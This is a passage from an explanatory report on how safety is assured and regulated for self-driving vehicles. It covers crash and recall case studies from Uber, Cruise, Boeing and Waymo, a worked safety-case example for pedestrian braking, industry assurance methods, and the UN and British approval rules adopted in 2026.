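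After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, so the pilot remained the main protection. The second crash followed just over four months later, and authorities around the world grounded the aircraft. Boeing then changed MCAS, which now compares two sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It activates only once per event, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. The NTSB asked the FAA to have manufacturers test pilots' responses with all the alerts that a real failure would produce.

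MCAS had no learned component, which made it easier to analyse but did not make it safe. Engineers could read every line of its code, but they still delegated a decision to it because of a wrong belief about how pilots would respond. The A320 at Warsaw had also followed its written rules, and its pilots could not override them in time.

### Waymo in 2025 and 2026

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November and filed a recall of about 3,000 vehicles in December. For driverless cars, a recall can be just a software update that the company installs itself.

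CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the Austin school district had recorded about two dozen illegal passes by late January 2026, at least four of them after the update. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while its buses were running, and Waymo refused.

On 12 January, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) gives this account from the NTSB's preliminary findings. The car had responded correctly before the human backup gave it the wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

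On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo installed the update, so the update clearly had not ended the behaviour. Most incidents could have come later even if each car passed buses less often, because Waymo's fleet was growing and much more of the school year fell after the update than before it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

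Waymo also says it drives more safely around school buses than people do. It mentions that human drivers in Austin used to commit over 10,000 school bus violations a year, a number the district has reportedly reduced. Waymo's claim may be true, but a comparison requires the number of stopped buses each group encounters, which neither Waymo nor the district has published. None of the Waymo incidents caused a collision, so they would not appear in the fleet's crash rates.

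On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near her primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. In Blad (2026), *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Waymo says the car detected her immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

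This comparison tests only whether the car reacted well once she appeared. NHTSA is also asking how the cars should behave near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a line of parents' cars with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Braking that slows a car from 17 to 6 mph would stop one going 15 mph within the same distance. If Waymo's modelled driver starts at the car's own speed, as in its study of the Chandler crashes, the model cannot test whether the car should have been going more slowly. The NHTSA and NTSB investigations were still open in late November 2026.

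Other recalls concerned road conditions. In April 2026, an empty Waymo slowed for a flooded road with a 40 mph limit but did not stop, which led to a recall of 3,791 vehicles. In June, the company recalled 3,871 more after at least 13 cases of cars entering closed freeway construction zones, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Waymo had already taken the cars off freeways while it worked on a fix.

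Waymo's cars were back on freeways by the autumn, and they again drove into closed lanes. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the recall filings, counts eight cases between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then restricted where the cars could go, but three more entered a closed area on 9 November. California's ban followed within days. On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall over closed lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it was still working on the remedy. Nobody was hurt in these incidents.

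Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over a collision in May. A Waymo had stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on without a new signal from the officer and collided with another vehicle. The company says it completed a software update to address this on 6 November.

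### Comparing the causes

| Case | What the machine decided | Assumption that proved false | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | To keep going, then not to brake hard | Pedestrians use crosswalks, and the safety driver watches the road | Driver was looking at her phone |
| Cruise | To pull over after a collision | Clearing the lane is safer than staying put | Remote assistants connected too late |
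| 737 MAX | To push the nose down | Pilots quickly recognise and correct a false activation | Pilots faced several alarms at once |
| Waymo, school buses | To pass a stopped bus | The November update had fixed the behaviour | In one case, a remote assistant gave a wrong answer |
| Waymo, closed lanes | To enter a closed freeway lane | Earlier fixes and restrictions would keep the cars out | None reported |
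| Waymo, police officer | To drive on after a signal to stop | The officer would stay in view | None reported |

Human backup failed in several of these cases for different reasons. Uber's driver was not watching the road, the MAX pilots had too much to attend to, and the assistant in Michigan had time to answer but answered incorrectly. Cruise's assistants never had a chance to intervene. A developer who writes "a human will intervene" in a safety case therefore has to show that the person will have the time, information and attention to do so.

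The cars also tended to lose information about things they had already detected. Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions, Cruise's lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away, and Waymo's stopped following the officer's order once he was hidden. A test that scores single images would miss these failures because they involve how the system connects one moment with the next.

Machine learning explains only some of the failures. It probably contributed to Uber's changing classifications and to the Cruise car's confident prediction that the pedestrian would be out of the way. But Uber's one-second pause and Cruise's rule about pulling over were design choices. A perfect detector might not have saved the aircraft either, because MCAS had no camera or classifier. Designers who replaced learned components with written rules would still have to decide what the machine should do when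 its information is wrong.

### Rates and hindsight

One accident can refute an assumption that something will not happen, but it cannot show how often it happens, because investigators choose cases for their outcome. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles. One death in that distance is over 160 times the American rate for human drivers. But this is a poor estimate of the fleet's death rate, because it uses only the route where someone died and leaves out Uber's driving elsewhere. Similarly, the Cruise investigation does not include a count of how often pulling over after a minor bump had prevented a second crash.

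Knowing the outcome also makes it seem more predictable than it was. Uber's pause before braking was meant to prevent sudden braking for false alarms, and 25 of the test fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents involved another vehicle hitting the test car from behind. The pause looks indefensible when judged by the one case in which a pedestrian was really there. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing it, but by then it was testing at 25 mph on a single loop, so the report is weak evidence about the drawbacks of removing the pause at 45 mph.

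Simulations of the accident can add to the distortion. Volvo calculated that with its own emergency braking and ideally working sensors, the car would have avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her path and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber calculated that its revised software would have classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and avoided her. Its engineers had changed that software after studying this crash, so the result confirms that they fixed this failure but is weak evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

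Companies can make the opposite mistake and treat an accident as unforeseeable because its details were bizarre. Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such a collision an "insane hypothetical". Nobody could have predicted that another car would throw this woman into the taxi's lane, but engineers could have asked in advance what the taxi should do if a person might be underneath it. Koopman warns against relying on developers' sense of what is reasonable instead of a systematic analysis of hazards.

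Documents written before an accident are the best protection against hindsight, because their writers didn't know the outcome. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 of its safety drivers breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine, retrained nine, and kept sending drivers out alone. It also trained drivers with dummies that stepped into the road away from crosswalks, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians who did the same. Uber had evidence against both of its main assumptions before anyone died, just as Boeing had evidence before its crashes that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond.

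## The safety case: combining the evidence into one argument

Nobody at Uber or Boeing had to compare the safety assumptions with the evidence against them. In a safety case, developers write down each claim with its evidence and assumptions. This makes conflicts between the evidence and the assumptions easier to find, although someone still has to look for them.

### A small safety case for braking

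Suppose the car may fail to stop in at most one of 10,000 encounters with pedestrians whom it will hit unless it brakes, which is the limit from the earlier calculation. With invented test results, the safety case might look like this:

- Top claim: in service, the car fails to stop for at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians whom it could avoid by braking.
  - Operational design domain: mapped city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, without snow or heavy rain.
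  - Detection claim: the car misses at most 1 in 20,000 of these pedestrians, or detects them too late.
    - Evidence: 60,000 encounters on a test track and in simulation without a missed or late detection.
    - Assumption: these encounters resemble those on real streets.
    - Defeater: hardly any of the encounters took place at dusk with pedestrians in dark clothes.
    - Answer: in 10,000 new tests at dusk, the car missed 4 pedestrians, so the developers restrict it to daylight until they have retrained the detector.
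  - Stopping claim: after detecting a pedestrian in time, the car fails to stop in at most 1 in 40,000 encounters.
    - Evidence: a proof that the braking rule works at every speed up to 50 km/h, and brake tests on wet and dry roads.
    - Assumption: brakes and tyres in service are as good as those in the tests.
  - Boundary claim: the car is outside its operational design domain in at most 1 in 40,000 encounters.
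    - Evidence: tests of how quickly the car detects heavy rain and finds a safe place to stop.
    - Assumption: rain rarely becomes heavy faster than it did in the tests.
  - Change claim: the developers will notice if any of these claims stops being true.
    - Evidence: monitoring of near misses, and repeated tests after every software update.
    - Assumption: near misses become more frequent before collisions do.
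  - Side claim: the car has no other way to fail, and the three failure rates add up to no more than 1 in 10,000.

The formula for failure-free tests gives 95 per cent confidence in the detection claim after 60,000 encounters without a miss. Another 60,000 of the same kind would not have removed the doubt about dusk. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety cases for Dstl, use "undercutting defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim and "rebutting defeater" for a reason to believe it is false. The lack of tests at dusk undercut the detection claim. The four missed pedestrians then rebutted it for dusk, because one miss in 2,500 is eight times the permitted rate. The developers' answer changes what the car may do, so they also have to remove dusk and night from the operational design domain.

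The side claim is easy to overlook. If the developers had allowed each of the three failures once in 10,000 encounters, the car could have met every subclaim and still failed three times as often as the top claim permits.

Engineers usually draw larger cases as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), goals are drawn as boxes that branch into smaller goals and end in evidence. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is a similar scheme. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that both GSN and CAE show how an argument is organised but offer little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough.

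### What the published methods add

UL 4600, first published in 2020, lists the topics that an autonomous vehicle's safety case must address. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or require particular tests. One topic is maintenance, which the braking case covers only in an assumption about brakes and tyres. If a mechanic replaces the windscreen and leaves the camera pointing two degrees to one side, the car's estimate of the position of a pedestrian 30 metres away will be off by about a metre. A team following the standard would have to consider this kind of error but might do it badly, which is one reason UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment.

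York's Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE) guidance (2022) covers the whole vehicle in its surroundings, while AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its eight stages address, in order, the operating context, hazardous scenarios, a safe operating concept, safety requirements, design, hazardous failures, operation outside the intended context, and verification. The operating concept would be an important addition to the braking case, which begins only when a pedestrian steps out, because a car that slows down beside a row of parked vehicles faces fewer emergencies.

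Assurance 2.0, by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes each step of reasoning explicit. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the method permits five kinds of step, and the braking case uses all five. The developers make "safe" concrete by defining it as a failure rate. They decompose the top claim into detection, stopping and the rest, and they calculate the total rate. They incorporate the test results as evidence. They also substitute a claim about people for one about the dummies used in testing. This substitution needs a side claim that the detector responds to the dummies as it would to people, which is missing from the list above.

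Under Assurance 2.0, developers also search for defeaters and either refute each one or openly accept it as residual risk. The slow response of Boeing's test pilot would have been a defeater for the claim that pilots quickly correct a false activation. The aim is a judgement so well supported that no credible new information would overturn it, which is demanding for a car on a public street because new information arrives every day.

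The "BIG argument" of Ibrahim Habli and colleagues (2025) combines the ethics assurance argument, SACE and AMLAS in one case. BIG stands for balanced (the case weighs safety against other ethical concerns), integrated (it joins the social and technical reasoning) and grounded (it keeps to established safety practice). Suppose one in 200 pedestrians in the braking case uses a wheelchair, and the detector misses one in 200 of them. These misses amount to only one in 40,000 encounters, so the detection claim can still be true even though the detector misses wheelchair users at 100 times the permitted rate. A separate fairness claim in the case would reveal this.

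### Waymo's and Aurora's safety cases

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo builds its safety case. It divides hazards into three classes: architectural ones such as a failed sensor, behavioural ones such as not braking for a pedestrian, and operational ones that arise in running the service. Waymo states an acceptance criterion for each testing method, then argues that the criterion is reasonable and that the method gives credible evidence that the car meets it.

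Waymo writes these arguments in tables, not diagrams. Two columns are unusual. One records what the evidence does not cover, which in the braking case would have included the missing tests at dusk. The other records the alternatives the company considered and why it rejected them. Favarò and colleagues describe their work as "a methods paper, not a results paper", and Waymo has not published the safety case itself.

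Two years later, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) set out twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it releases a new version. Several apply directly to braking for pedestrians. Waymo compares the car's collision avoidance with a reference, such as its model of an attentive driver, and the car's predicted collision rate with a human benchmark. It reviews encounters with pedestrians and cyclists separately. It also considers how often its staff still discover new situations that could cause severe injuries, since frequent discoveries suggest that many remain unknown. Other criteria concern cybersecurity, traffic rules, and cars that block traffic by stopping in awkward places.

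Waymo combines the twelve results by qualitative judgment rather than a formula. The staff responsible for each method write a report, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. All of them work for Waymo. No criterion automatically overrides the others, although a single event has blocked a whole deployment in the past. This flexibility is understandable, because a cybersecurity finding and a collision rate have no common unit. But it also means that a good average could outweigh a bad result for one group of people without outsiders knowing.

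The board also decides how to deploy a release, for instance by limiting its mileage or starting in one city. A release ten times as dangerous as Waymo's fleet has been so far would have 0.1 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles. If the first stage were limited to a million miles, the expected number of such crashes in that stage would be 0.1. The limit gives the company a chance to find the problem before many people are exposed to it, though it does not make the car any safer.

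Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published the structure of its safety case in 2021 as a tree of claims in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the truck drives proficiently, it fails safely when something breaks, the company keeps improving it, the truck withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. In spring 2025, Aurora announced that it had completed the case for driverless operation between Dallas and Houston and began carrying freight there.

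The claim about failing safely is harder to support for a truck than for a city taxi. At 29 metres per second (about 65 mph), a vehicle that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 53 metres, while a loaded truck that brakes at 4 needs about 105. A truck that stops in its lane on a freeway is also a hazard to everyone behind it.

| | Waymo | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the argument | Described, with an example | Published as a tree of claims |
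| Criteria for release | Published in general terms | Published as claims |
| Numerical targets | Mostly unpublished | Mostly unpublished |
| Evidence | Partly published, including crash data | Mostly unpublished |
| Completed safety case | Unpublished | Unpublished |

Outsiders can therefore check whether either company has left out an important topic, but mostly cannot check whether the evidence is sufficient. For example, Waymo's cars have failed to stop for school buses. Compliance with traffic rules is one of the twelve criteria, and for some behaviours the company measures it as a success rate per encounter. But Waymo has not published a target for stopped school buses, so outsiders cannot tell whether its cars missed the target or met one that was too lenient. Waymo (2025) itself says that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment.

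### How much confidence an argument deserves

Someone who approves a release wants to know how likely the top claim is to be true. Developers can estimate this by giving each piece of evidence a probability and multiplying, but only if the pieces are independent. Suppose they support the detection claim with track tests and simulations, each with a 5 per cent chance of being misleading. If the two are independent, the chance that both mislead is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, and the developers can report confidence of 99.75 per cent.

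But suppose they took the scenarios for both from the same traffic recordings. There is a 4 per cent chance that the recordings lack something important, in which case both the track tests and the simulations mislead. If the recordings are sound, each has only about a 1.04 per cent chance of misleading for a reason of its own, which still makes 5 per cent in total. The chance that both mislead is now:

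0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104² ≈ 0.0401

The remaining doubt is 4 per cent, sixteen times what the multiplication suggested. A third set of tests from the same recordings would hardly change this:

| Sets of tests | Doubt if independent | Doubt with shared recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 4.01% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 4.0001% |

Checking the recordings themselves against traffic from another source would be much more useful. If this reduced the 4 per cent to 1 per cent, two sets of tests would leave a doubt of about 1 per cent.

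Multiplication can also mislead when an argument depends on several claims all being true. The top claim about braking depends on the four subclaims and the side claim. If the developers are 95 per cent sure of each, multiplying gives 77 per cent. The true figure could be as high as 95 per cent if one hidden mistake would make all five false together, and it is 75 per cent if no two of them would be false together. Developers who don't know how the doubts are related can add them up. Five doubts of 5 per cent make 25 per cent, so confidence in the top claim is at least 75 per cent however the doubts are related.

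A confidence figure also doesn't measure how bad things are if the claim is false. Suppose the developers are 95 per cent sure that the car meets its collision limit, but its collision rate is 100 times the limit if they are wrong. If the rate is exactly at the limit when they are right, the expected rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or almost six times the limit.

Several methods are meant to calculate confidence in a whole argument, some of them using the Subjective Logic that researchers have applied to test data. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed such proposals in 2017. They found that proponents usually offered an example with a plausible result but no controlled test, and they constructed cases in which the techniques gave implausible results. In the templates for Dstl, Bloomfield and colleagues treat calculating confidence as a research topic. They expect that in many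 situations assessors will deal with the defeaters until they no longer consider them significant, and then call their confidence "adequate".

Independence is less disputed. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends that developers not assume it and that they measure how failures are correlated where they can. Probabilities are still useful for the parts of an argument that have good data, such as brake tests. For the argument as a whole, a list of the shared assumptions is probably more informative than a percentage.

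### The Nimrod review

A safety case can also be worthless. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had most probably come into contact with a hot air duct. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, on behalf of the Ministry of Defence, to find dangers like this one.

Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the accident (2009) concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented it. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise to confirm this. BAE Systems left around 40 per cent of the hazards open and around 30 per cent unclassified, and did not make this clear when it handed over the results. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without examining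 it properly.

One company's carelessness was only part of the problem. A safety case begins with the claim that the system is acceptably safe, and its writers then look for support, which encourages confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticized safety cases for this for years. Favarò and colleagues accept that the criticism may also apply to Waymo's format, which is why they added the columns for limitations and rejected alternatives.

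The problem gets worse when developers write the case late. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) find in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that many car makers still treat it as a task for the end of development. By then the tests are over, and the writers build the argument around whatever evidence they have. If the braking case had started from the finished 60,000 tests, its writers would have had little reason to ask about dusk. Loba and colleagues want developers to begin the argument with the first design concept and revise it along with the car.

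They also name avoiding liability as a main reason for having a safety argument. This may persuade managers to pay for one, but it gives the argument's writers a motive to leave out doubts that a court could later read.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but proposed calling them "risk cases". He wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and written by people who know and operate the system.

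### Whether safety cases make systems safer

There is very little experimental evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. For a 2017 NASA report, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill surveyed over 50 sources, interviewed about a dozen practitioners, and set out the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits. Reports of experience can show that engineers find the method useful, but not how many accidents it prevents, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same system without a safety case.

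Accident statistics are not much help either. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. But the inquiry into the fire made 106 recommendations, so if platforms became safer afterwards, it would be hard to tell how much the safety cases contributed.

Researchers could run a controlled experiment to test whether writing a safety case helps engineers find mistakes. They could give many teams the same design with twenty deliberate flaws, have a random half write a safety case, and count how many flaws each team finds in the same number of hours. The experiment would not measure whether companies act on what their engineers find.

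Safety cases are harder to study when companies don't publish them. When Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, nobody outside the company could look up which claim covered closed lanes, what evidence supported it, or whether a reviewer had raised a doubt. Companies have some good reasons to keep a complete case secret, since it may contain trade secrets and weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. They have much less reason to withhold a list of the case's assumptions and the defeaters they have accepted as residual risk. Outsiders could compare a published list with later accidents.

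### Arguing against the case

The best way to counter confirmation bias is to make someone responsible for attacking the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which experts from Britain, the United States and Germany looked for defeaters in the templates for Dstl. They also suggest writing a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false. For the braking case, a reviewer might argue that the car will hit children who run out from between parked vans, and look for evidence of this in near misses, customer complaints and other companies' accidents. The developers would then have to answer with evidence or change the car.

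This kind of review would probably have helped at Uber, where the defeaters were in the company's own records. It is less likely to find a danger that nobody involved has ever encountered. A long list of answered defeaters can also give false comfort if the reviewers raised only easy ones. (Researchers have begun to use language models to suggest defeaters, which may produce a longer list without producing the important ones.)

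Waymo separates the people who write its safety case from those who design and run the tests, and adds another independent reviewer inside the company. This reduces the temptation to defend one's own work, but the reviewers still have the same employer and the same interest in a launch. An outside assessor is more independent, but the Nimrod had one and it made no difference, so independence is not enough. Assessors also need access to the raw evidence, enough time and expertise to examine it, and the power to hold up a release. An assessor whom the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to use that power.

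Together, these criticisms mean that the existence of a safety case should count as very weak evidence that a system is safe. A case deserves more weight if people have seriously tried to refute it and failed, and its defeaters and the answers to them are the best record of how seriously they tried.

### End-to-end driving, spoken instructions and robots

The braking case separates detecting a pedestrian from stopping for one, but that separation may be impossible for an end-to-end driving system. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at Wayve, instead divide the case into requirements, testing and the period after deployment, and for each phase they consider people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment. This can help a team notice, for example, that nobody trained the people who label the images. But good work in every phase does not show how often the car will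 fail to stop for a pedestrian.

Vision-language-action (VLA) models drive using camera images and instructions in ordinary language. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, argue that earlier approaches do not address the hazards these instructions create, such as a passenger telling the car to reverse towards someone. They propose one argument pattern for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones. They divide driving into nine situations, including junctions, overtaking and reversing, and use the patterns to write part of a safety case for SimLingo, a research system that drives in a simulator.

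A diagram can easily cover nine situations, but not everything a passenger might say. "Keep going, he'll wait" may be harmless while a pedestrian stands on the pavement, but deadly a second later if he steps into the road. Yu and colleagues recognise that an instruction's safety depends on context, and leave ambiguous and hostile instructions to future work.

In the braking case, a car could now detect a pedestrian in time, have perfect brakes, and still drive on because the passenger told it to, which would make the side claim that the car has no other way to fail false. The developers could add a claim that no instruction can delay emergency braking, and support it with a separate monitor that receives no language input. Instructions such as "hurry up" could still make an emergency more likely. These models can also explain their actions in words, but an explanation is good evidence only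 if somebody has shown that it matches what caused the action.

A car can usually stop as a fallback, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines with learned control, points out that stopping can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or touching a person. For example, a robot helping a patient out of bed cannot safely stop halfway. Its safety case would need a different safe response for each stage of the task, with evidence for each.

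The survey also proposes counting a task as a success only if the robot completes it without an unacceptable violation. If a robot finishes 90 of 100 tasks but grips somebody too hard in 8 of those 90, its safe-success rate is 82 per cent. Such a result applies to one configuration, and a new gripper or a heavier load can invalidate it. The side claim in a safety case has to establish that guarantees about separate components add up to a guarantee about the whole machine, and the survey lists the question of when they do as an open problem.

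Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on language models from outside suppliers, who may update them without notice. They add that model developers discover some capabilities only after training, so they cannot derive all of a model's hazards from a specification. A car maker could prevent unannounced updates by storing a fixed copy of the model in each vehicle, but it would still have to find out what that copy does when a passenger says something nobody has tested.

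## Approval: what regulators demand and check before deployment

In Europe, an authority has to approve a new type of car before anyone may sell it, a system called type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the federal regulator mostly acts afterwards. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) points out that type approval is vulnerable to bad evidence in the test records and documents a manufacturer submits before launch, while self-certification is vulnerable to bad evidence in the reports that reach the regulator after launch. In Cruise's case, those reports left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

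### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two parallel texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both cover systems at Level 3 and above that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain.

The rules contain almost no numerical limits. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, quotes requirements from the draft such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service. Developers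 could tune a car to pass a fixed list of tests and it might still fail elsewhere, but without such a list, much depends on the assessor's judgement.

The manufacturer must first have a safety management system, a set of procedures for assigning responsibility for safety, finding hazards and acting on them. The system must cover development, production and the years in service, with regular internal and external audits. Uber's test division had no safety department or formal safety plan, so it would clearly have failed this requirement.

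A subtler failure might pass, depending on how the authorities read the rules. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposed change to the draft guidance that would replace a sentence expecting companies to develop and maintain their staff's competence through training with one about the existence of training plans. An auditor can easily check that a plan exists, but a plan doesn't ensure that staff follow it. Uber's drivers, for example, broke the company's policy against using phones at the wheel.

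The safety case must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under the draft guidance, manufacturers explain how they make this comparison, and no single approach counts as better than the others. The choice of approach can decide the result, for example when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A modelled driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops after about 22.5 metres, but one who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 33 metres with the same braking. An automated car that hits the pedestrian is worse than the first driver and may be better than the second. An authority therefore has to assess the modelled driver as carefully as the car.

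Manufacturers must also show that their test tools are credible. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require them to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (the simulator with its models of sensors, vehicles and traffic). A manufacturer whose simulated camera is unaffected by sun glare would have to say so, and the authority could then ask for track tests in low sun, but this works only for limitations the manufacturer knows about.

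The authorities can request demonstrations and run their own confirmatory tests, but these are too few to measure a failure rate. If a car stops in all of 100 staged encounters with pedestrians, the authorities can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails in fewer than about 3 per cent of such encounters. Three per cent is 300 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 in the braking example. A few tests can still show whether the safety case describes the car correctly. If the manufacturer predicts that the car will stop 4 metres short of a dummy and it stops 1 metre short, the authorities have reason to doubt the manufacturer's other predictions.

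After launch, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them. Each vehicle stores data about its automated driving. Investigators must be able to retrieve this data in a standard format, although the manufacturer supplies the information needed to interpret it. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* also lists a prohibition on self-modifying AI, which presumably stops a car from retraining itself on the road and becoming different from the version the authority assessed.

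The working group is already preparing a second phase of amendments and aims to finish the drafts by January 2029. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan would have to cover events like the San Francisco power cut, when many Waymo cars needed help at once. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, published by the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

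### Two agreements and the date of entry into force

Regulation No. 185 will enter into force about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and the parties have six months from then to object. If too few do, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force the same day. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gave January 2027 for the new rules, but WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave "roughly one month" after the vote.

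The regulation falls under a 1958 agreement among countries that use type approval, including Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union. The regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer with a German approval could sell the car in Japan without a second one.

The other text falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. The vote in June established it, but it does not bind any manufacturer until a country turns it into domestic law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start that process, and to give its reason in writing if it finds it cannot incorporate the rules. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations, partly because American law requires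 vehicle standards to be specific and objective. A safety case is not specific or objective in the way that a braking distance is.

Mutual recognition makes the first approval more important, because later countries may not repeat the assessment. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland's representative asked whether the competence required of approval authorities also applied to those that receive another country's approval. Britain's representative replied that the requirement applied only to the authority granting the approval. A country may therefore admit cars that its own officials lack the competence to assess.

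The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) raised a related objection in its comments on draft rules for automated vehicles. ETSC considers an audit alone insufficient for an authority to check whether a car obeys another country's traffic rules. It wants the car tested on that country's roads, including on whether it recognises that it has crossed the border.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles in the European Union, with requirements for safety management, virtual testing and reporting once the vehicles are in use.

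### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation as self-driving in addition to technical approval. The government may authorise it only if it passes the self-driving test. To pass, the vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, meaning that its own equipment controls it and nobody is watching the road in order to intervene immediately. It must also do so safely and legally in the places and circumstances for which it is intended.

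The Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A van that crosses a solid line to pass an obstacle would therefore not automatically fail, but somebody has to decide how often such infractions are acceptable. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, which the authority has to judge in light of a statement of safety principles.

The Act requires principles that aim for the level of safety of careful and competent drivers and for better road safety overall. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose joint report led to the Act, had consulted on three standards: being as safe as a competent and careful driver, being as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and being safer than the average driver. Some respondents considered all three too low. Others were concerned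 about how the risk would be distributed, or wanted a measurable standard. The Act's wording addresses the concern about low standards better than the other two, because nobody measures how often careful and competent drivers crash, and overall road safety can improve while pedestrians become less safe.

In June 2026, the government published ten draft principles for consultation. It decided against separate principles for explainability and cyber resilience. Both decisions are defensible, because explainability matters more for investigating and fixing failures than for safe driving itself, and UN Regulation No. 155 already requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity. But unlike an ordinary driving error, one cyberattack could affect every car with the same software on the same day. Comparing the cars with human drivers does little to help judge that risk, because human drivers have no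 shared software to attack.

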